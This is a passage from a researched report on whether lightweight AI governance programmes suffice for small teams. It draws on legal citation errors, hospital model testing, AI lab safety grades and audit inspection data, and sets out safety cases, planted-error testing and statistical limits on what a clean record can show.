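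The clearest case came in April 2026, when Sullivan & Cromwell, one of Wall Street's most prestigious firms, filed an emergency motion with invented and misquoted authorities. The firm already had compulsory training that told lawyers to "trust nothing and verify everything", and its office manual required them to check every AI-generated citation independently (Wilbur, 2026, *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors*). They didn't follow the manual, and the firm's ordinary citation check also missed the errors. The firm's list of corrections had around three dozen entries, some of them clerical slips unrelated to AI (ABA Journal, *Elite Wall Street law firm apologizes for error-laden motion created by AI*).

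Lawyers from the opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, found the mistakes, and they had a strong reason to look for them. The ratings team has no opponent checking every rating for faults, so a similar failure there could go unnoticed for much longer.

These cases show that a large firm with a thorough written policy can still fail. They don't show how often this happens, and they attract more publicity than a solo lawyer's mistake would. The problem has also grown everywhere. *Commit or Abstain?* reports that one public tracker listed 2,203 court matters by October 2026, 1,264 of them from that year.

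Many of the people responsible are not lawyers. Pfefferkorn set aside 160 US cases in which people represented themselves, more than the 114 involving lawyers. An updated version of *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) gives a count from April 2026 that includes 803 people without lawyers, 509 lawyers and 16 judges. People without lawyers have the least capacity of anyone in court, which is probably part of why they account for so many cases. But they have no organisation to govern, so their errors are of little use for comparing small firms with large ones.

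### Hospitals that test their own models

Hospitals offer a better comparison because researchers started with a national survey rather than a list of failures. Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Health Affairs*, studied how US hospitals use predictive models, which estimate risks such as a patient falling or getting a serious infection. They also asked whether each hospital had tested its models on data from its own health system. These tests matter because a model that works well on a vendor's data may do badly with different patients.

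Nong and colleagues found that 65 percent of US hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61 percent had tested them locally for accuracy and 44 percent for bias.

Hospitals were more likely to have done local tests if they had high operating margins, had developed their own models, or belonged to a larger health system. In a University of Minnesota research brief, Nong explains that better-funded hospitals can design models for their own patients and evaluate them in-house, while hospitals with less money buy products "off the shelf". Of all the hospitals that used models, 79 percent had some from the company that supplied their electronic health records.

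This is the strongest evidence here that capacity matters. A hospital with no data scientists can't easily test a vendor's model, even if its managers want to. The ratings team has a similar problem with the model it buys, though it at least knows its own subject.

The link between resources and testing may still be weaker than it looks. Hospitals that build their own models have to test them along the way, which partly explains their higher rate of testing. Hospitals with high margins may also have better managers, who would arrange tests even on a smaller budget. The hospitals reported on themselves, so a thorough trial and a quick look at a few records could both count as a test. The study did not measure whether patients fared better where hospitals tested more.

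The figures also date from a 2023 survey by the American Hospital Association, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*. Hospitals may well test more now.

Membership of a health system is the most useful of the three for small teams. A small hospital in a large system may be able to call on the system's analysts and use tests another hospital has already run. If that explains the difference, a small organisation can share capacity without growing, as small firms would by sharing an ethics board under Torkestani and Mansouri's proposal.

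### Wealthy AI developers with poor grades

Well-funded companies that build advanced AI have not always earned good safety grades. The grades below come from the latest AI Safety Index, published in July 2026 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI. An A+ is worth 4.3 points and an F is worth none.

| Developer | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Summer 2026 score |
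|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 |

Kulp (2025), in *It's 'kind of jarring'*, pointed out that Meta, which did badly in the winter edition, is one of the "Magnificent Seven" American technology stocks. Meta and Alibaba could each pay for almost any governance programme they wanted. xAI has raised billions of dollars, yet the reviewers found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team. Google DeepMind is backed by one of the world's richest companies and still came third.

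Seven AI and governance experts graded the companies on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for controlling AI that could threaten humanity as a whole), governance and accountability, and information sharing. Each reviewer graded each company against absolute standards and chose how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged the results. The highest grade for existential safety was a D+. The evidence came from public material up to 3 June 2026 and a survey of the companies.

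The grades therefore depend more on what companies disclose about their practices than on how their models affect people. Ten of the 37 indicators cover information sharing, more than any other area. A company that tested its models thoroughly but published nothing would score badly. Some indicators use safety benchmark results, but as eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes, the scores do not certify how safely a model performs in use.

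The three best grades went to well-funded companies, and DeepSeek, one of the smaller developers, came second to last, which could suggest that resources matter. But the institute says that some of the recommended improvements, such as publishing a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy, would take relatively modest effort. Magic had already published a framework. Alibaba, a much larger company, had not, and it is too rich for a shortage of money to be the reason.

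In other cases, the companies have plenty of staff but have not given them enough power. The reviewers advised OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override its Safety Advisory Group, and they could not tell which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement. A team of eight could adopt a rule that any reviewer may stop a rating, and it would lose only the income from late ratings.

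Competition also weakens the incentive to govern AI well. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous limits, and that some had made the promise depend on what competitors did. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents this as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have replaced it. These companies had more money than almost any others in the field, but they also had more to lose by pausing.

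All nine developers could afford a compliance department, so the Index can't show whether a team without one would do worse. It does show that having the money for good governance doesn't guarantee it.

### Audit firms under inspection

Very large and very small organisations do the same job in auditing, so their work can be compared. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects firms that audit companies listed in the United States. Its inspectors check some of each firm's finished audits for serious deficiencies, meaning that the auditor signed off without enough evidence. The rates below come from the PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025), and some of the 2024 figures for smaller firms were still estimates when it was published.

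| Auditors | Inspected | Seriously deficient, 2023 | Seriously deficient, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) | Every year | 26% | 20% |
| Eight mid-sized US firms outside the global networks | Every year | 53% | 52% |
| Smaller firms outside the global networks | At least every three years | 67% | 61% |
| Non-US members of global networks | At least every three years | 35% | 26% |

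In 2024, the audit deficiency rate at smaller independent firms was about three times the Big Four's. Large firms can pay for technical specialists, training and extra reviewers, all of which the PCAOB's staff cited as reasons for their recent improvement.

Some of the gap may come from how the PCAOB inspects. Every year it inspects firms that audit more than 100 public companies. It inspects the others at least once every three years, so the figures for small firms cover a different group each year. It also picks most of the audits it reviews because they look risky. In 2024, inspectors expected to report serious deficiencies in about 19 percent of randomly chosen audits and 37 percent of those chosen for risk, although the two rates were almost equal the year before. A firm with only three public clients gives inspectors few audits to choose from, so its results may not be comparable with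 those of a firm with hundreds. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Procedures* warns against treating an inspection report as an overall rating.

Yearly inspections might themselves make large firms better. In 2023, inspectors found serious deficiencies in about 96 percent of the audits they reviewed at small independent firms they had never inspected before, according to the PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2023 Inspection Activities* (2024). But an inspection every few years did not seem to help much. Of 82 small independent firms that the PCAOB had inspected before, the deficiency rate rose at 26, fell at five and barely changed at the rest. Yearly inspections are not enough either, since mid-sized firms get them and about half of their reviewed audits are still seriously deficient. The rates at those firms also varied widely in 2023, from near 10 percent at some to between 80 and 100 percent at others.

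The last row of the table is more encouraging for small organisations. These firms each audit no more than 100 US-listed companies and are inspected as infrequently as the smaller independent ones, but their rate in 2024 was less than half as high. A global network can give its members shared methods, training and experts to consult, much as a health system can for a small hospital. The comparison is rough because some members are large firms in their own countries, such as Deloitte's Canadian firm, which is the biggest of the Big Four there.

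A small firm can also do well without a network. Ellis (2026) reports that De Visser Gray, which has a single office in Vancouver, received an excellent review for 2025, as did Deloitte in Canada.

The newest US results cover the six largest firms, all of which improved. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, report that the Big Four's combined deficiency rate fell to 8 percent in 2025. At the next two firms by size, the rate fell from 60 percent in 2024 to 34 percent at BDO, and from 48 to 33 percent at Grant Thornton. The gap with the Big Four narrowed in percentage points, but the two firms' rates were still about four times as high. EY credited a $1 billion investment in technology and staff for its fall from 28 to 5 percent.

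That explanation is convenient for EY, and some observers doubt it. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) calculates that the Big Four's rate would have been between 14 and 17 percent if earlier trends had continued, and that a drop as large as the actual one would happen by chance about once in 14,000 times. The post suggests that the regulator may have become more lenient, since the Securities and Exchange Commission had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget and staff. It acknowledges that this is speculation, because the law keeps the inspection process secret. Internationally, however, the share of inspected audits with at least one finding rose slightly in a 2025 survey by a group of audit regulators, according to Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*. The 2024 figures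 are therefore a safer guide to the effect of size than those for 2025.

Even a true deficiency rate measures how well auditors work rather than how often investors are harmed. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) says that only one of the 312 audits inspected at the six largest firms in 2025 led to a correction of the client's accounts. The center represents the audit profession and so has an interest in making this point, but an auditor can skip a necessary test on accounts that happen to be right. Similarly, the ratings team could publish a correct rating from a source that nobody checked.

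### Capacity, incentives or neither

These results can be sorted by whether more money would have prevented the failure. At many of the hospitals it probably would have, since testing a model needs data and people who can analyse them. More money would probably also have closed part of the gap between the Big Four and small independent auditors, and let lawyers check quotations that they could confirm only in a paid database. These results concern capacity, and they suggest that the ratings team is at a disadvantage when a check needs scarce skills or expensive data.

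More money would not have led Alibaba to publish a safety framework or kept the largest developers from weakening their promises to pause. Those cases are about incentives, and so are the penalties for invented citations. Gordon Rees's $55,000 penalty came to about $34 for each of its lawyers. In 2023 a New York court fined two lawyers $5,000 for the same kind of error, which is far more per person. In Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), Pfefferkorn said it might take a "ruinous" fine to get lawyers' attention. In Shavell's model, firms take too little care when they are too poor to pay for the harm they cause. Here a firm may instead be so rich that it hardly notices the penalty, although bad publicity probably hurts a famous firm more.

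Sullivan & Cromwell could afford to check its citations, and its reputation gave it a strong reason to do so. But it failed to follow an existing rule on an urgent filing, much as LiteLLM's team knew it should cancel an exposed key and never did. A bigger budget or a stronger motive doesn't reliably prevent such lapses. Software that blocked a filing until someone had confirmed each citation would be more likely to prevent them, and it would work the same way in a small firm as in a large one.

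The nine-in-ten figure from the court cases isn't evidence of either a lack of capacity or weak incentives, because calculating a risk would also require the total number of briefs. The Big Four's sudden improvement in 2025 can't support either explanation until someone establishes whether the audits or the inspections changed.

The ratings team could address a lack of capacity by sharing an analyst with other small publishers, as hospitals in one system may do. Weak incentives are harder to fix from outside. The exempt companies that wrongly vouched for their own accounting controls didn't have to let an auditor test those controls, and they saved money by not doing so. If the team's founder loses income whenever a rating is late but not when it is wrong, the founder may ignore a shared analyst's warnings.

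## What evidence would show that a small team's programme is sufficient

If a founder can ignore an analyst's warnings, clients need another way to tell whether the programme protects them. A programme is sufficient if it is shown to keep the risk to others below a stated level, so the team has to state that level first.

### Stating a claim that could prove false

A claim is testable when the team states the harm, the people it would hurt, the highest acceptable rate, and the models and uses the claim covers. A promise such as "we check our ratings carefully" can't be tested, because nobody has said what would count as failure.

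| Part of the claim | The ratings team's version |
|---|---|
| Harm | A released rating at least two grades too kind or too harsh, on the evidence available that day |
| To whom | Clients who rely on the rating, and the supplier it describes |
| Rate | No more than one a year in 10,000 ratings, with 95 percent confidence |
| Model | The current model version, instructions and data sources |
| Use | Choosing suppliers of ordinary goods, but not of medical parts |

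The words "on the evidence available that day" are necessary because a supplier can fail even when its rating was sound. If one in 200 suppliers in the safest grade becomes insolvent each year, a single insolvency in that grade doesn't prove the team made a mistake.

The rate also needs a reason. In the running example, one serious error costs 2,000 clients €1,000 each, so one a year costs the average client €1,000, compared with the €3,000 that the ratings save. Clients might accept that, but suppliers get none of the savings and could reasonably ask for a stricter limit on harsh errors. The team shouldn't choose the rate alone, because others bear the loss.

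A team can find out before testing whether a test could support its claim. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) argues that safety tests provide evidence about some claims but not others, and that it is possible to calculate which.

### A short safety case for the ratings team

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, evidence, and the arguments that connect them.

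The ratings team argues that if the AI drafts no more than 20 seriously wrong ratings a year, and reviewers catch at least 95 percent of them, then no more than one a year should get past review on average. This holds only if every rating is reviewed and the system stays as it was when the team tested it.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The AI drafts at most 20 seriously wrong ratings a year | Errors that reviewers stopped, plus those found after release | The count leaves out errors that nobody has noticed |
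| Reviewers catch at least 95 percent | A test with planted errors | Real errors may be harder to spot than planted ones |
| No rating goes out without review | A software block, its logs, and attempts to get round it | Someone with administrator access could switch it off |
| The system stays as it was when tested | A fixed model version, and saved cases that the team re-runs every week | The provider could change the model without notice |

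A failure in any row undermines the conclusion. The last row is hard for a small team to control because the team rents its model. Lee and colleagues point out that providers may update a model outside the system owner's control, so the owner can't assume it is still using the version it tested.

A safety case can also merely rubber-stamp a decision, which Feakins and colleagues describe as "paper safety". They also discuss a criticism by Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who thinks that safety cases harm developers' reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. This is a fair warning for a busy team of eight, but the table above would take them an afternoon and help them decide which evidence to collect next. They could reduce the risk of a rubber stamp by asking a large client to look for flaws in the safety case, since the client would lose money if it were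 wrong.

Feakins and colleagues criticise frontier AI developers for tending to write safety cases after building the system, to justify releasing it. In older safety-critical industries, developers work on the case from the design stage until the system goes out of use. The ratings team would do better to write its table before choosing a model, while it can still choose one whose version it can keep fixed.

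### Testing the reviewers with planted errors

Suppose an outside tester adds 60 deliberately faulty ratings to the review queue, and the reviewers stop 54 of them, or 90 percent. With only 60 trials, the true rate could plausibly be from about 80 to 95 percent (the 95 percent confidence interval).

If the AI drafts 20 seriously wrong ratings a year, reviewers would miss one at a catch rate of 95 percent and four at 80 percent. The test hasn't shown that reviewers catch at least 95 percent, as the safety case claims. The team could either claim only that reviewers miss no more than about four serious errors a year, or improve its review and repeat the test. If reviewers then caught all 60 errors, the team could say with 95 percent confidence that they miss no more than about 5 percent, which would support the safety case's claim.

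More planted errors would give a narrower range. At a catch rate near 90 percent, the team would need to plant about 140 errors to estimate the rate to within five percentage points, and more than 800 to estimate it to within two.

The design of the test matters as much as its size:

- *Resemblance*: the planted errors should copy mistakes that the team has actually made or nearly made. Obvious ones will flatter the reviewers.
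- *Variety*: a good average can hide a weakness. If ten of the 60 errors involved an outdated source and reviewers caught only four of those ten, the team would have a serious problem despite its 90 percent.
- *Frequency*: 60 planted errors in three months would make serious errors about thirteen times as common as usual, and people search harder when they keep finding things. Spreading the errors over a year would be more realistic.
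- *False alarms*: a reviewer who rejects every rating catches every error. The tester should also record how many sound ratings the reviewers stop.
- *Containment*: the software must block every planted error from publication, or the test itself could mislead 2,000 clients.

### What a clean record can show

A team that has found no serious errors will want to say that it makes none. But a clean record only puts an upper limit on the error rate. If each rating has a chance *p* of being seriously wrong, and the ratings are independent, the chance that *n* ratings contain no serious errors is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 percent upper limit is the value of *p* at which a clean record would happen only 5 percent of the time:

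(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *n* is large

| Ratings checked, all sound | Upper limit on the error rate | Serious errors a year this still allows |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 18% | 1,800 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

The 15 runs without a breach in Voroshilov's experiment belong in the top row. Whether such an upper limit is low enough depends on the tolerance set beforehand. In *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), an AI evaluation method wrongly admitted none of 20 components, which put the upper limit on its rate of wrongful admissions at 13.9 percent. The method passed because the tolerance had been set at 20 percent. It would have failed with the same result if the tolerance had been 10 percent.

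Even a team that releases four serious errors a year would have about a 30 percent chance of finding none in a sample of 3,000 ratings. To support a claim that it releases no more than one a year, the ratings team would need 30,000 ratings with no serious errors, or three years' output. If rechecking each rating took an hour, it would take one person more than 17 years to check them all.

The standard is also hard for good teams to meet. A team that averaged one serious error every two years would have about a one-in-five chance of making none in three years. One error raises the number of ratings required from 30,000 to about 47,000, and two raise it to about 63,000. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, likewise find that each additional failure greatly increases the testing needed. The model will probably change within three years,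 so much of the record would describe a system that the team no longer uses.

Doctors face the same problem when a drug trial finds no cases of a feared side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long. If the ratings team's follow-up would find only half of its serious errors, finding none in 3,000 ratings could still mean as many as 20 a year, rather than ten. Waiting for complaints is an especially weak way to find errors. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that regulatory guidance on drugs advises against using voluntary reports to estimate how common a side effect is.

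The formula also assumes that an error in one rating doesn't make an error in another more likely, which is false when many ratings share a data source. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the sample size by a "design effect", 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of ratings in each group and *ρ* measures how similar their errors are. Suppose the 3,000 ratings draw on 120 sources, with 25 ratings per source and a *ρ* of 0.1. The design effect is 3.4, so the 3,000 ratings provide about as much information as 880 independent ones, and a clean record would be consistent with up to roughly 34 serious errors a year.

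Salako and Zhao found that when test results are correlated, a perfect run can sometimes give less confidence than a run with a few failures. This could happen, for example, if a long series of successes suggests that the tests were repeating one another.

Even large developers often leave out the numbers needed to settle such questions. Kaur looked at nine public safety documents for frontier models and found only one result with exact counts of both harmful outputs and trials. None of the documents gave enough information to correct for correlation. In Anthropic's document for Claude 2, four of 328 prompts produced a response judged harmful, but the company had sampled five responses to each prompt. Readers can't work out from those figures what share of responses were harmful, which is the rate relevant to users. The ratings team would make a similar mistake if it rated one supplier every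 month for a year and counted the results as twelve independent successes.

Finally, the sample must come from the ratings that clients use. If the team rechecked only large listed companies because their accounts are easy to find, finding no errors would not show that errors are rare in its ratings of small private suppliers.

### Ranking the evidence

The kinds of evidence below run from weakest to strongest.

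| Evidence | Example from the ratings team | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A written policy | A rule that a second person approves every rating | Whether anyone follows the rule |
| Proof that a control exists | A software block on unapproved ratings | Whether the block is always on |
| Proof that it worked over a period | A year of logs with an approval for every release | Whether the approver would notice an error |
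| Tests designed to break it | Planted errors, and attempts to get round the block | Errors that the testers did not think of |
| Outside replication | An outsider rates 100 suppliers again from the original sources | Faults in the sources themselves |
| Measured outcomes among recipients | What later happened to clients and suppliers | Why it happened, and harms too rare to appear |

The order reflects how closely each kind of evidence relates to the harm. Sullivan & Cromwell had a strict written policy when it filed invented citations, and LiteLLM's certificates covered standard controls, not the weakness that attackers used.

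Passing a test designed to break a control can be much stronger evidence that the control works than a long period without incidents. Kaur gives the example of a test that an unsafe system would pass 10 percent of the time and a safe one 90 percent of the time. A pass therefore cuts the odds that the system is unsafe by a factor of nine. An evaluator using ordinary test prompts to tell whether the harm rate is one in 1,000 or half that would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to get the same assurance.

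The test has to distinguish between safe and unsafe systems, though. If it also flagged 85 percent of safe systems, a pass would reduce the odds that a system is unsafe by only a third. An expert's hundred attempts to get a bad rating past the reviewers count as one trial if each one builds on the last.

Outcomes are the most persuasive evidence, but they need careful interpretation when the output is a forecast. Suppose the team puts 6,000 suppliers in its safest grade and predicts that one in 200 will become insolvent within a year. If the prediction is accurate, about 30 should fail, although the number could usually vary between 20 and 41 by chance. If 60 failed, the grade would be too generous, even if the team could defend each rating separately.

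Outcomes also take time to appear, so a new team has none to show. Sometimes nobody can tell even afterwards whether a rating was right, for instance if every client dropped a supplier because of its rating and the supplier then failed for lack of customers. Lee and colleagues note that developers in this position often argue that the AI system is no worse than whatever it replaces. The ratings team could compare its work with ratings written entirely by people. But often nobody has tested the old method, and without such a test the comparison is not reassuring.

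### Four levels of assurance

Readers of an audit report need to know how much the auditor checked and how much the auditor took on trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026), a paper led by the research institute AVERI, proposes four AI Assurance Levels for companies that build frontier models.

| Level | What auditors do | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
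|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Test one system for weeks or a few months, with some internal documents | Intentional concealment, and gaps between documents and practice | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2: moderate | Spend months interviewing staff, reading decision records and repeating some internal tests | Problems in areas they didn't sample, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3: high | Monitor the whole company for years, with full access to its models | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
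| 4: very high | Monitor continuously, with several independent teams, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Entirely new ways of evading the checks | Several million dollars a year |

At level 1, auditors largely accept what the company tells them. At level 2, they rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves, so they can detect carelessness and selective use of favourable results. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought the technology for level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and for level 4 in late 2027, if large investments began soon.

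The proposal describes its cost estimates as very uncertain. Several contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, and would probably gain work if the proposal succeeded.

A small frontier developer could afford the lower levels. $600,000 would be about 0.13% of Magic's $465 million in funding. Level 3 could cost as much each year as the $4 million training run that Magic reported.

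The ratings team couldn't afford even the cheapest level, which costs $300,000, because it has only €200,000 in the earlier example. But it doesn't need most of what that money buys, such as tests of whether a system could help make biological weapons. The team can copy the move from level 1 to level 2, in which auditors stop relying on the company's word. A reviewer could interview all eight people in two days, rerun a sample of past ratings, and confirm that the tested model is the one in daily use.

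Small size removes one source of audit error. Brundage and colleagues warn of "portfolio blindness", in which auditors examine a company's best-behaved product and miss a riskier one. They say a level 1 audit reveals little about a company as a whole, unless the company does almost nothing besides run the audited system. The ratings team comes close to that exception, provided it isn't using a cheaper model for some suppliers without disclosing it.

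No reviewer the team hires could inspect the internals of the provider's model, so that part of the system would stay at whatever level of assurance the provider had obtained. The team should also avoid the labels, because a client who saw "level 2" on a €20,000 review might imagine months of work by a group of specialists.

### Harms too rare to count

Suppose a wrong rating could lead hospitals to drop the only maker of a vital part, and the team wants this to happen in fewer than one in 100,000 ratings. To show this from its track record alone, the team would need 300,000 ratings without such an error, which would take 30 years. Kaur likewise concludes that for catastrophic harms from AI below a certain rate, no test set of practical size can establish safety, and developers need other kinds of evidence.

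The best-known calculation of this sort is in Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, which uses US accident figures for 2013. Driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. That would take 100 cars driving day and night about 12.5 years. To estimate the death rate to within 20 percent, the cars would need to cover 8.8 billion miles.

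By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They had about three crashes involving serious injury or death, 95 percent fewer than the 58 the company estimates human drivers would have had over the same distance. This is strong evidence about serious crashes. Even a record this large is much weaker evidence about deaths alone, because at the national rate in Kalra and Paddock's figures, human drivers would have caused only about three deaths over that distance. Quartz (2026) reports that critics also want more independent evaluation, because much of the data comes from Waymo or its partners.

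Waymo describes its crash data as retrospective and uses a separate safety case to judge whether its cars are ready for the road. Feakins and colleagues similarly argue that aircraft engines are safe to use because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, not because nothing crashes during tests. Engineers test what happens when a bird hits an engine, but this is one step in a longer argument that the engine is safe.

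An argument from design can replace evidence from rare events with checks that people can run often. For example, the ratings team could have its software refuse to publish a rating of any company on a list of medical suppliers. A tester could then try to publish a rating for every company on the list and learn in one afternoon whether the control works, instead of waiting decades for a disaster. The list might still be incomplete, but an outsider could check for missing suppliers.

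Combining controls can also reduce the amount of testing needed, but only if the controls fail independently. Suppose a dangerous rating can get out only if two controls both fail, and testers put 900 dangerous cases through each control without either missing one. By the 3/*n* rule, each control misses at most about one case in 300, so both would miss the same case at most about once in 90,000. Showing this by testing them together would take 270,000 cases. If both controls look up the supplier in the same outdated register, however, they can fail together, and the 1,800 successful tests provide little evidence about how they would handle a company that the register omits.

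Salako and Zhao give another reason to start from the design. They find that operational testing is futile unless the assessor already has a certain confidence in the system, because without it even favourable results will eventually make the assessor less confident that the system is reliable enough. A sound design is one source of that initial confidence.

The team still needs to record what happens, because designs have faults their makers didn't foresee. A single near miss could show that the list of medical suppliers is incomplete, though a record without failures can't prove that the hospital error will never occur.

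### When to reopen the judgement

Evidence about a programme goes out of date when the team or its work changes. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an audit's conclusions should lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them stop being true. They would review slow-moving things such as governance once or twice a year, review releases and incidents as they happen, and monitor a system's behaviour continuously. But they acknowledge that nobody has agreed how large a change must be to require another review, so a small team has to set its own threshold.

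| Trigger | Why the old evidence may not apply | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Reach grows from 2,000 clients to 3,000 | Each error now costs clients €3 million instead of €2 million | Ask clients again what error rate they accept |
| The team adopts a more capable model | Errors may be rarer but more convincing | Repeat the planted-error test with errors from the new model |
| The AI starts publishing some ratings itself | The measured catch rate belonged to human reviewers | Withhold that permission until the new process passes its own test |
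| The most experienced reviewer leaves | The test may have measured mostly that person's skill | Test the replacement before relying on them |
| Someone stops a serious error by luck after review has passed it | The catch rate may be lower than the team believed | Look for similar errors, then revise the safety case |

A provider can update the model without anyone on the team deciding to switch. The weekly run of saved cases is meant to catch this. If more than a few ratings change and nobody can explain why, the team should stop publishing until it finds out.

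Near misses are the trigger a busy team is most likely to dismiss, since nothing bad happened. When errors are rare, however, one failure can be more informative than a clean record. Kaur considers a test of 520 prompts, used to judge whether the harm rate is one in 1,000 or half that. A single harmful output provides about 1.7 times as much evidence as a clean result. For the ratings team, two serious errors within three months should reopen the case at once, because a team that averaged one a year would have such a quarter only about 3 percent of the time.

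Because every pause costs the founder money, the contract with clients could list the triggers and let a client representative demand a review. It could also have the claim expire on a set date, such as twelve months after the last test, even if nothing seems to have changed.

### Studies that could settle the general question

All of this evidence concerns one team. To learn whether lightweight programmes are adequate in general, researchers would have to compare many teams and measure errors the same way in each.

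A survey could supply the denominators that the court database lacks. *Standard Elements in Studies of Adverse Events and Medical Error (SESAME)*, a guide to reporting research on medical harm, describes a Swedish study that offers a model. The researchers included all of the country's large hospitals and random samples of its medium and small ones, 28 out of 72. They calculated that 2,000 admissions would be enough to estimate a 5 percent rate of preventable harm to within one percentage point. Researchers could sample AI outputs from large, medium and small publishers in the same way, and have independent experts check them without knowing who produced them. They would have to count fairly common mistakes, because if serious errors are as rare as the ratings team's four in 10,000, a sample of 2,000 would probably contain no more than one.

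Comparing companies on either side of a legal size threshold would give better evidence than a survey, which might show that small teams make more errors without showing that their governance is the cause. Companies just below a threshold should resemble those just above it except for the rules they must follow. Once the EU's high-risk rules apply, researchers could make this comparison at the 750-employee limit for relief such as simpler documentation. If companies just below the limit make no more errors than those just above it, that would be good evidence that the extra paperwork does little to protect people.

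Such studies can mislead if companies deliberately stay small to avoid the heavier rules, because those just below the line might then differ from those just above it. If larger companies have stricter duties to report incidents, they may appear worse only because they report more, so outsiders would have to measure the errors. And a result for companies of about 750 people might not apply to a team of eight. The American thresholds for frontier developers are even less useful for such comparisons, since too few companies are near them.

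Researchers could also introduce a programme in some places and not others. *Impact of a dual-prevention nursing risk-management system on in-hospital adverse events* reports a two-year study that did this with 120 hospital patients. Seven of the 60 patients under the new system had an adverse event, compared with 19 of the 60 who received the usual care. The study measured the right kind of outcome, harm to patients rather than completed forms. But it was not a full randomised experiment, and with only 26 patients harmed, the true reduction could be from 6 to 34 percentage points.

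A randomised trial of small AI teams would be more convincing. It could compare three groups: teams that carry on as before, teams that add a few simple controls such as a release block and a second reviewer, and teams that add those controls and also get an outside check. If teams with only the simple controls did as well as those with the outside check, that would be the best evidence so far that lightweight programmes are enough. If only the outside check helped, that would be the best evidence so far that they are not.

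It is hard to choose an outcome that is common enough to count. To detect a fall from four serious errors in 10,000 ratings to two, researchers would need almost 120,000 ratings in each group, and someone would have to check them all. They could run a much smaller trial by planting errors and counting how many the teams catch. If every planted error were an independent trial, about 200 in each group would usually be enough to distinguish a catch rate of 80 percent from one of 90 percent. Errors planted in the same team are not independent, so with ten per team and a within-team correlation (*ρ*) of 0.1, each group would need about 380 errors, or roughly 40 teams. The researchers should publish their definition of an error and their analysis method before the trial starts, and test the teams again a year later, when the programme is no longer new and a release is late.
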